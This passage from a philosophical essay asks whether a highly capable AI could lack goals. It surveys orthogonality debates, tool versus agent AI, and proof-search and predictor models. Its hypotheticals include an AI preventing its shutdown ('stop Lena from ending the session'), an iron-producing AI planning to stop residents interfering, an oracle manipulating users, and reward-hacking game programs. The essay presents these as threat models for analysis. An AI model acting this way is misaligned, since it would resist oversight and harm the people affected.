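The other way is to build the connection into the mechanism. The machine might print whichever answer it calculates is more probable, without considering what printing it would achieve, just as the mercury in a thermometer rises without comparing readings. A machine like this could be strongly inert. A base model is a plausible example, because it only gives probabilities for the next token, and a separate program picks one. As with Othello-GPT, only the developers wanted accurate predictions.

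Total indifference is therefore a poor explanation of why a machine is useful, although no behaviour could refute it. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers watch an expert and try to infer what reward the expert is pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one of them is always the function that is zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal if nothing earns a reward. We can just as easily invent a function that gives 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to everything else. So we can describe any machine as wanting nothing or as wanting exactly what it did, and neither description helps us predict what it will do next.

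### Whether understanding could create motivation

Several philosophers doubt that a machine could become extremely intelligent and keep a goal as silly as making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who worry about such machines use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence, which a machine would need to escape human control, also includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such machines suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

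Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider this thought without changing its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is still the number of paperclips, by which switching is nearly always a mistake. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch, but for the sake of paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that a machine might also change its goals to make its promises more credible or to resist blackmail.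 In these cases too, the machine would adopt the new goal because doing so serves a goal it already has.

Peter Railton's challenge is about how minds learn. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, nobody could easily remove a machine's ethics without damaging its general intelligence. Research finds that psychopaths, despite their reputation for cold rationality, have serious trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Railton also argues that building up knowledge depends on cooperation. For example, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely in more situations than cars that each used their own data to gain an advantage.

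The evidence about psychopaths only weakly supports a claim about machines, because one abnormality in a human brain might cause both problems. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that skill at moral reasoning is an ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A paperclip maximiser might give excellent moral advice and have no interest in following it. This doesn't fully answer Railton, who is talking about a capacity both to notice what matters ethically and to respond to it. But he hasn't shown that machines can't learn to notice without learning to respond.

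Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague, because it leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long that can't hold any paper. Nobody could answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. Petersen calls the resulting problem Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that it had all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything.

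Petersen thinks the machine could escape the dilemma by making its goals and beliefs cohere, since coherence is a standard but is too formal to be a goal. To find out what it is for, the machine would consider what its designers wanted and conclude that it should make *useful* paperclips. Because software can be copied and merged, the machine would see no sharp line between its own goals and other people's. It would then try to reconcile everyone's goals, which looks a lot like ethics. The argument has many steps, and Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. The argument also doesn't apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify exactly.

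Häggström describes another way his defence of stable goals could fail. Suppose there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then give up paperclips. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but admits that his argument about the paperclip maximiser assumes it is false. Even if the Tall Order were true, it wouldn't guarantee our safety. If morality required maximising pleasure, the machine might replace human beings with beings that felt more pleasure.

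The most controversial part is the last, which is a version of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. (Realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer hold both.)

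Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism doesn't have the consequence the argument needs. Consider an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends good advice, but never feels the slightest motivation to do what she says is right. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that she sincerely *judges* that lying is wrong, however intelligent she is. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, isn't comforting.

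This is a good reply to the usual kind of internalism, which is about what counts as a moral judgement. Yudkowsky identifies a rarer kind, which holds that understanding what is right would motivate any being. Its defenders could say that the paperclip maximiser doesn't really understand morality, even if it can predict everything people will ever say about right and wrong. But then "understanding" requires more than capability, and a machine could be extremely capable without it.

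### Whether the replies protect an inert machine

These replies are meant to show that a machine could keep a bad goal however much it understood. Müller and Cannon briefly ask whether a superintelligent machine could lack any motivation, and whether such a machine would be dangerous, but they leave both questions open. It isn't obvious that an inert machine would remain without goals the way a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal.

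Häggström's argument about stable goals doesn't show that an inert machine would stay inert. The paperclip maximiser resists changes to its goal because they would lead to fewer paperclips, but an inert machine has no goal that would give it a reason to resist acquiring one. It also has no reason to acquire one. Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that almost everyone agrees an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if it would promote one of the agent's goals. You have no such reason to put up an umbrella if you don't mind getting wet. An inert machine would therefore stay inert until something else gave it a goal, and it wouldn't then return to being inert.

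The first of Bostrom's three ways doesn't help either, because an inert machine has no strong desires that could override a motivating belief. Suppose that believing suffering ought to be relieved produces a faint wish to relieve it. The wish would make little difference to a paperclip maximiser, but in an inert machine it would have no competing desires and might determine everything the machine did. So if the anti-Humeans are right, a belief can motivate an inert machine more easily than a machine with a powerful goal.

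The second way is more promising, since developers could try to keep the machine from acquiring motivating beliefs, for instance by teaching it only chemistry. In an excerpt in *Superintelligence 9*, the philosopher John Danaher suggests that an agent might not need true beliefs to get what it wants. But people would want an inert machine mainly for its true beliefs. A predictor like the one Bengio and colleagues propose might have to consider statements about what ought to be done. The third way would also work if the machine had nothing like beliefs, since it then couldn't have motivating beliefs. If the alien machine had no goal either, it would be something like a very powerful calculator.

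Dung's reply about amoralists also works well for inert machines. Such a machine could write flawless moral philosophy, and an internalist could explain its indifference by saying that it makes no sincere moral judgements. But the reply succeeds because it treats internalism as a claim about how to describe a mind. It doesn't answer Nagel, who thinks that recognising a reason can move someone, or Railton, who suspects that the two kinds of learning depend on each other. Dung does report a principle that would answer Nagel, that something can motivate a superintelligence only by contributing to goals it already has. If so, reasoning could never move an inert machine. But the principle is close to Sinhababu's rule about reasoning, which anti-Humeans reject.

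Petersen's argument is a bigger threat to weak inertness than to strong inertness, because a strongly inert machine has no vague goal to clarify. But suppose a weakly inert machine has the goal of answering questions well. That goal doesn't specify how much detail to give or what to do if a question rests on a mistake. If the machine considers why its designers wanted answers, it will conclude that they wanted useful ones, and how useful an answer is depends on what people do with it. The machine would then care about what happens after it answers, so it would no longer be weakly inert. Developers could avoid this by giving the machine an exact rule for scoring its answers, the kind of simple goal that Petersen exempts.

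### Whether a task-bound goal can grow

Jebari and Lundborg argue that a machine with a task-bound goal will stay inert outside one narrow domain, however intelligent it becomes. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because it can combine with a belief that there is salad nearby to produce a desire to eat the salad. A task-bound goal is barely productive. They say that AlphaZero, a chess program, wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position but doesn't want to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

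Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The world can confirm or correct a belief, but not a desire. Looking out of the window can show you that it is raining, but it can't show you that you should want rain.
2. So a machine can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer.
3. A desire that comes from a task-bound desire is no more productive than the original. AlphaZero can come to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but this won't make it want paperclips.
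4. Therefore a machine that has only task-bound goals can't give itself a broader one by learning more.

The conclusion is aimed at Bostrom's later suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from a powerful enough search process. If the argument is sound, it also applies to a strongly inert machine, which has no desires to derive new ones from.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because an observation might cause a desire without confirming it. Hume's argument from truth has the same gap. A Humean who accepts Sinhababu's rule will accept the second step as far as reasoning is concerned, but an anti-Humean won't.

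It is also unclear why AlphaZero pursues its goal only through chess moves. By Jebari and Lundborg's definition, an agent that wants a winning position is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring one about. If AlphaZero learned that someone was about to unplug its computer, the same desire should make it try to prevent this. Its goal may be to win only by choosing among legal moves, in which case more knowledge wouldn't broaden the goal. Or the goal may already be broad, and AlphaZero doesn't try to protect its computer because it knows nothing about plugs. We can't tell from its chess games which explanation is right, because it receives only board positions and produces only moves.

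Jebari and Lundborg describe a machine of the second kind, called Iron Ore AI. It wants to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it knows so little that its creators mistake it for a specialised machine. Its original desire stays the same as it learns more. It discovers that a lot of ore lies under people's homes and that the best way to get it is to remove the homes. It realises that the residents will object and starts planning how to stop them from interfering.

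Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, because real machines have much narrower instructions than people suppose. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, follows rules such as changing direction when it bumps into something, but it doesn't want a clean room. They make the same point about a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a program scores points by saving sheep and a wolf can kill its character. Tegmark says the program learns to preserve its life. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves scores well, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator.

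This is a useful warning against reading too much into a machine's behaviour, but it is less reassuring about AI agents built on language models. Developers now build general agents on purpose, and users give them goals in ordinary language. Someone who tells an agent to increase a company's iron production has given it something very like Iron Ore AI's desire, and the agent already has the information that people live in houses and don't want to lose them.

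The exception for outside influence matters even more. Jebari and Lundborg accept that animals with broad desires evolved from simpler organisms, and they treat natural selection as a kind of outside programmer. They expect a similar process to be slow in machines unless researchers guide it. But reinforcement learning is a guided process, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights is outside the model. It could give a model a broad goal that nobody chose, just as natural selection gave animals broad desires, without violating their premise. Dung thinks that in reinforcement learning the reward function seems to determine the final goal. For example, some game-playing programs circle endlessly to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung is less sure about purely supervised learning, because Butlin argues that it can't produce goals.

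Their argument therefore applies only while a model's weights stay fixed and nobody gives it instructions. If the argument is sound, a model with no goals, or only task-bound ones, won't reason its way to broader goals under those conditions. It may still acquire them in the next round of training.

### Which theories allow an inert machine

The table covers only what each theory allows in principle.

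| Theory | Strongly inert machine | Weakly inert machine |
|---|---|---|
| No belief necessitates a desire (the separability claim) | Coherent, unless having beliefs requires some desire or other | Coherent |
| Every action needs a desire (the action claim) | Possible only if the machine solves problems without acting | Possible, because the desire can end with the answer |
| Belief is a disposition to act on one's desires (Stalnaker) | Would have no beliefs, but might still be capable | Possible |
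| Some beliefs motivate any mind that fully grasps them (McDowell) | Impossible once the machine grasps one | Impossible once it grasps one about what happens after it answers |
| Recognising a reason moves a rational agent (Nagel, Scanlon, Korsgaard) | Possible if the machine recognises no such reasons or isn't fully rational | Possible if the reasons it responds to concern only its answers, or if it isn't fully rational |
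| Sincere moral judgement motivates (internalism as Dung reads it) | Possible, but it would make no sincere moral judgements | Possible, but it would make none about the effects of its answers |

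## Tool AI, and whether solving hard problems needs goals

If every action needs a desire, a strongly inert machine has to solve problems without acting. Tool AI, which reports answers or plans to people but doesn't act on them, looks like a way to build one. Somebody still has to want the answers and use them, and the main proposals differ over who.

### Who does the wanting

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) compares two programs that begin with the same calculation. Each finds the action $A$ that would most increase some quantity $P$, given a fixed body of data $D$. The agent then carries out $A$, while the tool displays $A$ with its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves any action to the person reading the screen. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its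 top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky concludes that programmers could turn an agent into a tool by replacing the last instruction, as long as the calculation was a separate step. The tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad plan first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone about the plan.

Karnofsky acknowledged that this might not be possible on some routes to advanced AI, such as copying a human brain without understanding how it works. Language models turned out to be closer to this exception than to Google Maps. Their developers didn't write one step that lists options and another that scores them, so there is no last instruction to replace. A developer can still restrict a model to putting text on a screen, but nobody can simply read off what, if anything, the model is maximising when it composes that text.

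Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes several types of advanced AI. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues long-range aims on its own. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* quotes the book's definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". An oracle can be a tool in this sense. A pocket calculator, for example, is a narrow oracle that already beats any human at arithmetic. But an oracle can also be an agent that can act only by answering. Such an oracle has goals of its own, so people have to rely on those goals being harmless or on keeping it confined. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some of Bostrom's worries about oracles. For example, an oracle might steer its users towards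 easy questions or change the world to make it easier to predict, whereas Karnofsky's tool would have no reason to do either.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Some of the services develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, although no single system would have an overall goal. The desires would belong to all the people and organisations that commission work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of Google Translate and AlphaGo, which were separate programs, and reports Drexler's view that there was no reason to write one AI that could both translate and play Go.

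Developers have since built single language models that can translate a contract, write a program and discuss a Go opening. This counts against Drexler's forecast more than against his design, because a company can still use one model for a thousand separate jobs, each of which ends when the customer gets the result. The design works only if the model doesn't carry a goal from one job to the next, and it is unclear whether a language model has one set of desires or a new set in each conversation. A large enough collection of services could also behave like an agent. If one service sets a company's strategy, another hires people and a third checks the profits, the company may pursue profit single-mindedly even though each service stops when it finishes its task. Drexler accepted that people could also build general agents and, according to Slate Star Codex, hoped the services would help guard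 against them.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Later in 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky's criticism of the institute. He thought that "just make suggestions" was easy to say in English but hard to program. Karnofsky had sketched a program that looped through every possible action and reported the best. Google Maps doesn't do this even for routes, because there are too many to check, so it uses shortcuts to find a good one.

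For harder problems, most of the work is finding the shortcut. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Proving that some positions need at least 20 moves took 15 years, and producing a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer took another 15. A machine that improved on this would have to do original computer science, which Karnofsky's loop leaves out.

The display step is also harder than it looks. If Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, there may be no one who can check that the protein will fold as predicted. So the tool has to choose something short for the user to read, and Yudkowsky asked how it would choose.

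Suppose the program picks the report that will make the user's beliefs most accurate. In a case Yudkowsky borrowed from an online commenter, a patient asks such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that he will certainly die soon whatever he does. The patient then takes his own life, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead picks the report that will lead to the best result, it might tell him something false because believing it would do him good. In both cases the program chooses words for their effect on a person, which Karnofsky said a tool wouldn't do.

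This is a strong objection to a tool that chooses its explanations by their effects, but a tool doesn't have to. *Superintelligence 16* separates two searches that are easy to run together. If $U$ is the number of paperclips, a program could look for the plan $p$ or the message $m$ that satisfies

$$\max_p\, E[U \mid \text{someone carries out } p] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_m\, E[U \mid \text{someone reads } m].$$

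A program that searches for plans will rank a repulsive plan above a persuasive one if the repulsive plan would make more paperclips, even if nobody would ever agree to it. Making the plan sound nicer wouldn't raise its rank. A program that searches for messages will rank the persuasive one higher. Karnofsky's tool searches for plans, provided that it then prints the plan by a fixed rule. The user might still overlook something terrible in the plan, but the program wouldn't have hidden it. However, a fixed rule may print something as unreadable as Deep Blue's search tree. The more a developer trains the program to produce explanations that people find convincing, the closer it gets to searching for messages.

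Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without a person approving each action. We notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones we interact with. He was right, but these examples are evidence about what people will build, not about what is possible.

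### When a search turns up an agent

Bostrom warned that a tool's search, if powerful enough, could come up with the kind of plan an agent would make. That plan could be the answer the tool gives. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources you have. It argues that the tool is the most useful of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that you could ask for a million paperclips and tell the tool to stop there. Another replied that "suggest a plan and stop" only limits what the tool does, and the plan it suggests may still involve building an agent.

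The post's conclusion that the tool is *motivated* to make us turn it into an agent doesn't follow. Google Maps can rank the motorway first without being motivated to get you onto it. Likewise, the tool could rank "make me an agent" first and be indifferent to whether you did it. The danger is that a user follows the advice, perhaps without realising that doing so creates an agent, since the plan might be long and the agent might be a side effect.

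*Tools versus agents* is more optimistic about what a person can do with such a list. It imagines a superintelligent tool whose suggestions begin with pages of ways to kill everyone, followed by ways to lobotomise everyone. The good solutions might not appear at all. But the list is still useful, because it shows the developers that the tool has misunderstood them, and they can correct it before anybody acts. An agent with the same misunderstanding would have carried out the first item. This works as long as people can recognise the mistake by reading the list.

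While it is still running, a search can also use things outside the problem it was set. Bostrom describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm tried many arrangements of components, scored the output of each, and made variations on the best. One successful circuit, which looked as if it shouldn't work, turned out to be a crude radio. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

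It would be odd to say that the algorithm wanted to listen to the computers next door. A circuit got a high score if its output oscillated, wherever the oscillation came from. The algorithm could find this trick because it was testing physical circuits in a room near those computers. It couldn't have found it if the researchers had tested the circuits in a simulation with no computers nearby. So the means a search can exploit depend on what its candidates are connected to, even when the closest thing to a desire is a score.

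### Following a goal through a long proof search

Yudkowsky made a deeper objection to tools four years before Karnofsky's post. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that even an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs goals in order to decide how to think. He was replying to the common suggestion that an oracle wouldn't need goals because it would only answer questions. Right answers are a tiny fraction of what a machine could print, so to produce one it has to plan what to find out and which methods to use. We overlook this because answering questions feels effortless to us. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything, but you looked at your watch because you wanted to answer.

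The watch is a problem for this argument because it also hits a small target without wanting to, since only one of the 720 times it can show is right. The watchmaker did the planning beforehand. A machine can therefore give improbably good answers without choosing how to think, if evolution, an engineer or a training algorithm has already found a procedure that works. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when no existing procedure will produce the answer and the machine has to work out what to try.

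A long proof is a good test. Suppose that Lena, a mathematician, gives a machine a conjecture to prove in a formal language, in which a simple program can check every step. If there are 30 sensible moves at each point and the proof takes 20 moves, the number of sequences is

$$30^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{29}.$$

A machine could go through the sequences in a fixed order, as a thief might try every combination on a padlock. It wouldn't be choosing anything, and it could be strongly inert. But even at a billion sequences a second, it might need about eleven trillion years.

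To finish sooner, the machine has to choose which partial proofs to extend. One standard method is to keep a list of them and give each a score $v(s)$, an estimate of the chance that the partial proof $s$ will lead to a complete one. The machine extends the partial proof with the highest score, scores the results and repeats. When a lemma doesn't help, the scores on that branch fall and the machine switches to another.

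The machine now has a goal, because it selects each step for its expected effect on whether it completes the proof. It is therefore no longer strongly inert. But the goal is task-bound. Every option is a move in the formal language, and the score depends only on the symbols in the partial proof, so Lena reaching for the plug doesn't get a score.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a proof checker accepted its proof. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. General language models have since overtaken it, but it showed that a machine can direct a difficult search using a score unrelated to anything outside the proof.

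The machine might also have to divide its time. Suppose lemma A has a 30% chance of helping and would take an hour to prove, while lemma B has a 20% chance and would take ten minutes. B offers a 2% chance per minute and A offers 0.5%, so the machine should try B first. This looks more like the planning that Yudkowsky had in mind, but it is still harmless if Lena has set a fixed amount of computing time and the machine can only divide it among lemmas.

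Now suppose that Lena is in a hurry. She connects the machine to the internet and lets it write its own programs and rent more processors. "Rent a thousand processors" is now competing with lemmas A and B, and the machine can't compare them by looking at symbols. It needs to estimate something like

$$P(\text{it finds the proof} \mid \text{it does } x),$$

where $x$ can be any event it is able to cause. "Stop Lena from ending the session" is also a possible value of $x$, and it may get a high score. Lena's request hasn't changed, but the goal now reaches beyond the problem.

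Yudkowsky is right that a machine which chooses how to think has a goal, at least in the thin sense. He adds that this goal must give rise to others, such as improving the machine's code and acquiring information, but these become subgoals only if the machine can choose them and its score reflects what they would achieve. A program that searches for a proof by scoring formal moves with a fixed function has no goal about the outside world, however hard the theorem is.

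Relying on this has two difficulties. First, nobody writes the score in a trained network. Second, although AlphaProof would have had little opportunity to learn about plugs, a language model that works on proofs has read about plugs and shutdowns. Its goal stays limited to the problem only because of the options it has and the habits it picked up in training, and the developers can't inspect those habits the way they could inspect $v(s)$.

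The other difficulty is that most hard problems aren't in mathematics. A biologist can't find out what a protein does by manipulating symbols alone, and somebody eventually has to do an experiment. Karnofsky had considered this. His tool would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, would print a recommendation for what to collect and why. People could also allow it a short list of safe actions, such as searching Google, and stop reviewing particular steps once these had proved reliable. A person would decide on each experiment until experience showed that it was safe to delegate, which would make the research slower.

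### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern's argument from competition is based on how slow people are. By Amdahl's law, if people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times faster. If a machine takes an hour to design an experiment and a scientist takes an hour to review it, $h$ is one half, so even an infinitely fast machine would only double the pace. As the machine gets faster, its owner gains more by removing the reviewer.

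People may also stop being useful reviewers. In "advanced chess", where players can consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked between moves the machine suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that people seldom want advice itself. They would rather reach their destination without driving than get excellent directions from Google Maps.

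The person using the tool is also easy to replace. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* points out that anyone can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep finding actions that make some goal more likely, and to carry them out. Better tools therefore make better agents, and even if most people were content with tools, somebody would build an agent for fun.

Karnofsky replied to an early version of this argument, that people would build agents in a race for power. He said that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent was unlikely to slow down and use the institute's theories for making it friendly, so the remedy was security to stop such people. That was a fair point against the institute, but he was conceding that tools wouldn't win by themselves. Drexler disagreed and argued, as Gwern notes, that narrow tools would still win economically.

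The argument from competition shows that businesses have a reason to remove people, which isn't always a reason to give the machine a goal. *Superintelligence 15* imagines a program that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into accurate, engaging books. Nobody supervises it, but it isn't trying to write as many books as possible or to have any effect on readers. Such a program would be fast and still weakly inert. *Superintelligence 15* considers these programs plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where a designer can give all the necessary direction in advance, and running a company isn't one of them.

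Gwern's other argument, which is more relevant to whether capability needs goals, is that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions, because a system that can act can direct its own learning and computation. Suppose a machine has to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy softens, to within one degree. If it learns from tests that somebody else ran at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand of them. If it picks the temperatures itself, it can test at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough. In general, for an error of $\varepsilon$, choosing the data can reduce the number of examples from around $1/\varepsilon$ to around $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

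The advantage can be even larger when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a record of random movements shows almost nothing about how to do it. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts based on the result can learn to do it. Learning from experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A program trained only on good drivers gets no examples of how to recover from a skid that a good driver wouldn't get into. AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and learned from its wins and losses.

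Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, in which case it is a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The main condition, as Gwern states, is that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares only the best systems of each kind. An inert machine could be worse than the best agent and still be capable enough to do most of what people want.

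A further problem is that Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some of the earlier words than to others. A base model does this through a fixed pattern of multiplications, using numbers it learned by predicting text. Giving one word more weight than another doesn't dispose the model to bring anything about.

Even choosing data doesn't take much of a goal. The machine testing the alloy could follow the rule "test the middle of the remaining range", which would be the same even if the laboratory were about to close. Its choices do affect the world, since somebody has to heat a real piece of metal, but all it controls is the temperature. AlphaGo's goal is similarly confined to the board. Gwern's examples therefore support the claim that systems learn better when they can choose and try things, but not the stronger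 claim that systems need to care what happens outside the problem.

### Curiosity as a drive and as a means

Good researchers look into things nobody asked them to, usually because they are curious. Curiosity is a desire, and a very productive one in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, because it can direct behaviour almost anywhere. If research required curiosity, a machine that did research couldn't be inert.

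*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a machine could do by calculation what curiosity does in people. People will rush to investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom and may take a passing interest in a discoloured patch of ground. A machine with no such feelings could study cases in which idle investigation had proved useful and adopt a policy, which might be to always check on squawking and to dig up odd patches of soil when digging took little effort. The supplement compares this to protecting pawns in chess. A good player protects a pawn when doing so helps her win, and would play worse if she became fond of the pawn.

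The calculation is called the value of information. If $U(a)$ is how much an option $a$ would achieve, the value of learning the answer to a question is

$$E\big[\max_a E[U(a) \mid \text{answer}]\big] - \max_a E[U(a)].$$

The first part is how well you expect to do if you choose after hearing the answer, and the second is how well you expect to do if you choose now. For Ramsey's walker at the crossroads, this value was the 2 units of trouble he would put up with to ask the farmer.

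The formula also depends on the machine preferring some outcomes to others. If the machine were totally indifferent, every option would be worth the same to it, so no answer would be worth finding out. Calculation can therefore replace curiosity only by relying on another desire.

A machine's reason for investigating affects when it stops. A machine with a drive to discover things always has more to discover, and may want to keep going after Lena has her proof. A machine that gathers information only to answer her question has no use for more once she has the answer. Only the second machine could be weakly inert. But if it wanted to be as certain as possible, it could keep checking forever, since it could always raise its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%. Its developers would have to give it a penalty for each check or a stopping point.

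So whether curiosity becomes a drive depends on how people build the machine. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* expects a superintelligence to use the calculation because it is more efficient, but allows that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. Developers sometimes install a drive on purpose. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are so rare that a program playing at random hardly ever scores, so it has little to learn from. Gwern mentions a 2016 method by Marc Bellemare and colleagues that gets round this by giving the program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, whether or not they lead to points.

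### What having a world model implies

A system that can answer questions about anything probably needs a world model, an internal representation it can use to make predictions. If world models and goals always came together, an inert machine with wide knowledge would be impossible. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that sounds close to that premise.

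Richens and colleagues' theorem is about agents that are given a goal and choose actions to reach it. The environment has a limited number of situations, all visible to the agent, and its rules don't change. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal in a large class, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. Some of these goals take many steps. The theorem shows that anyone who knows what a competent agent would do for each goal can work out, approximately, how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent must therefore contain this information. The approximation improves as $\delta$ gets smaller and the goals get longer.

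The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a robot is in front of a sticky door and we want to know how often a push will open it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open *more than* $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open *at most* $k$ times in ten pushes. A competent robot will choose the option that is more likely to succeed. If it presses red when $k$ is 5 and blue when $k$ is 6, it is acting as if the door will open about six times in ten. We can infer this from its choices without looking inside it. The choices of an agent that can handle only one-step goals don't give us enough information to do this, and Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent needn't contain a world model.

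This rules out a general agent that acts on habit alone, with no information about what its actions lead to. It doesn't show that a system with a world model must have goals. The theorem takes the goal as a given input, and the proof doesn't cover what the system would do without one. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board but shows no sign of preferring that either side win. The result fits the separability claim quite well, because it shows that competently pursuing many different goals requires something like beliefs, but not that having beliefs requires goals.

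This is only limited reassurance in practice, because a world model is most of what an agent needs, and anyone who has such a model can run it in the kind of loop AISafety.info describes.

### The strongest problem-solvers in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest general problem-solvers are language models trained partly by reward, and people increasingly use them as agents. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Karnofsky had expected the most capable AI to work like Google Maps instead. Gwern's prediction about what people would build has been much more accurate than Karnofsky's or Drexler's.

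The success of language model agents trained with reward isn't a fair test of whether hard problems require goals, since nobody has put as much money and computing power into a general system trained without reward. AlphaGo's history suggests that reward helps a great deal, but AlphaGo's goal concerned only the game of Go. The agents' success is also compatible with their having only modest goals that end with each task. But it does mean that anyone who proposes an inert alternative has to explain how it would match their performance.

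The best evidence on the other side comes from scientific models that only predict, such as AlphaFold 3 and GraphCast, a weather forecasting model that Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. GraphCast learned from about four decades of weather records to predict conditions six hours ahead, and it reaches ten days by feeding its own predictions back in. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of the 1,380 measures that Lam and colleagues compared. It goes through the same calculation for every forecast, so it doesn't decide what to compute, and it is hard to say what a desire would do in such a system.

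These models show that a machine can be better than any person at a difficult scientific task without choosing its next step. But the tasks have a fixed form, and people had already made the choices. Meteorologists decided where to put the weather stations, and biologists spent decades picking proteins and working out their structures in the laboratory, which gave AlphaFold its training examples. Nobody has yet shown that a machine could do this work too while remaining as inert as GraphCast. Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor for any statement people can put into words, to find out how far prediction can go.

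## Training a predictor to have no preferences

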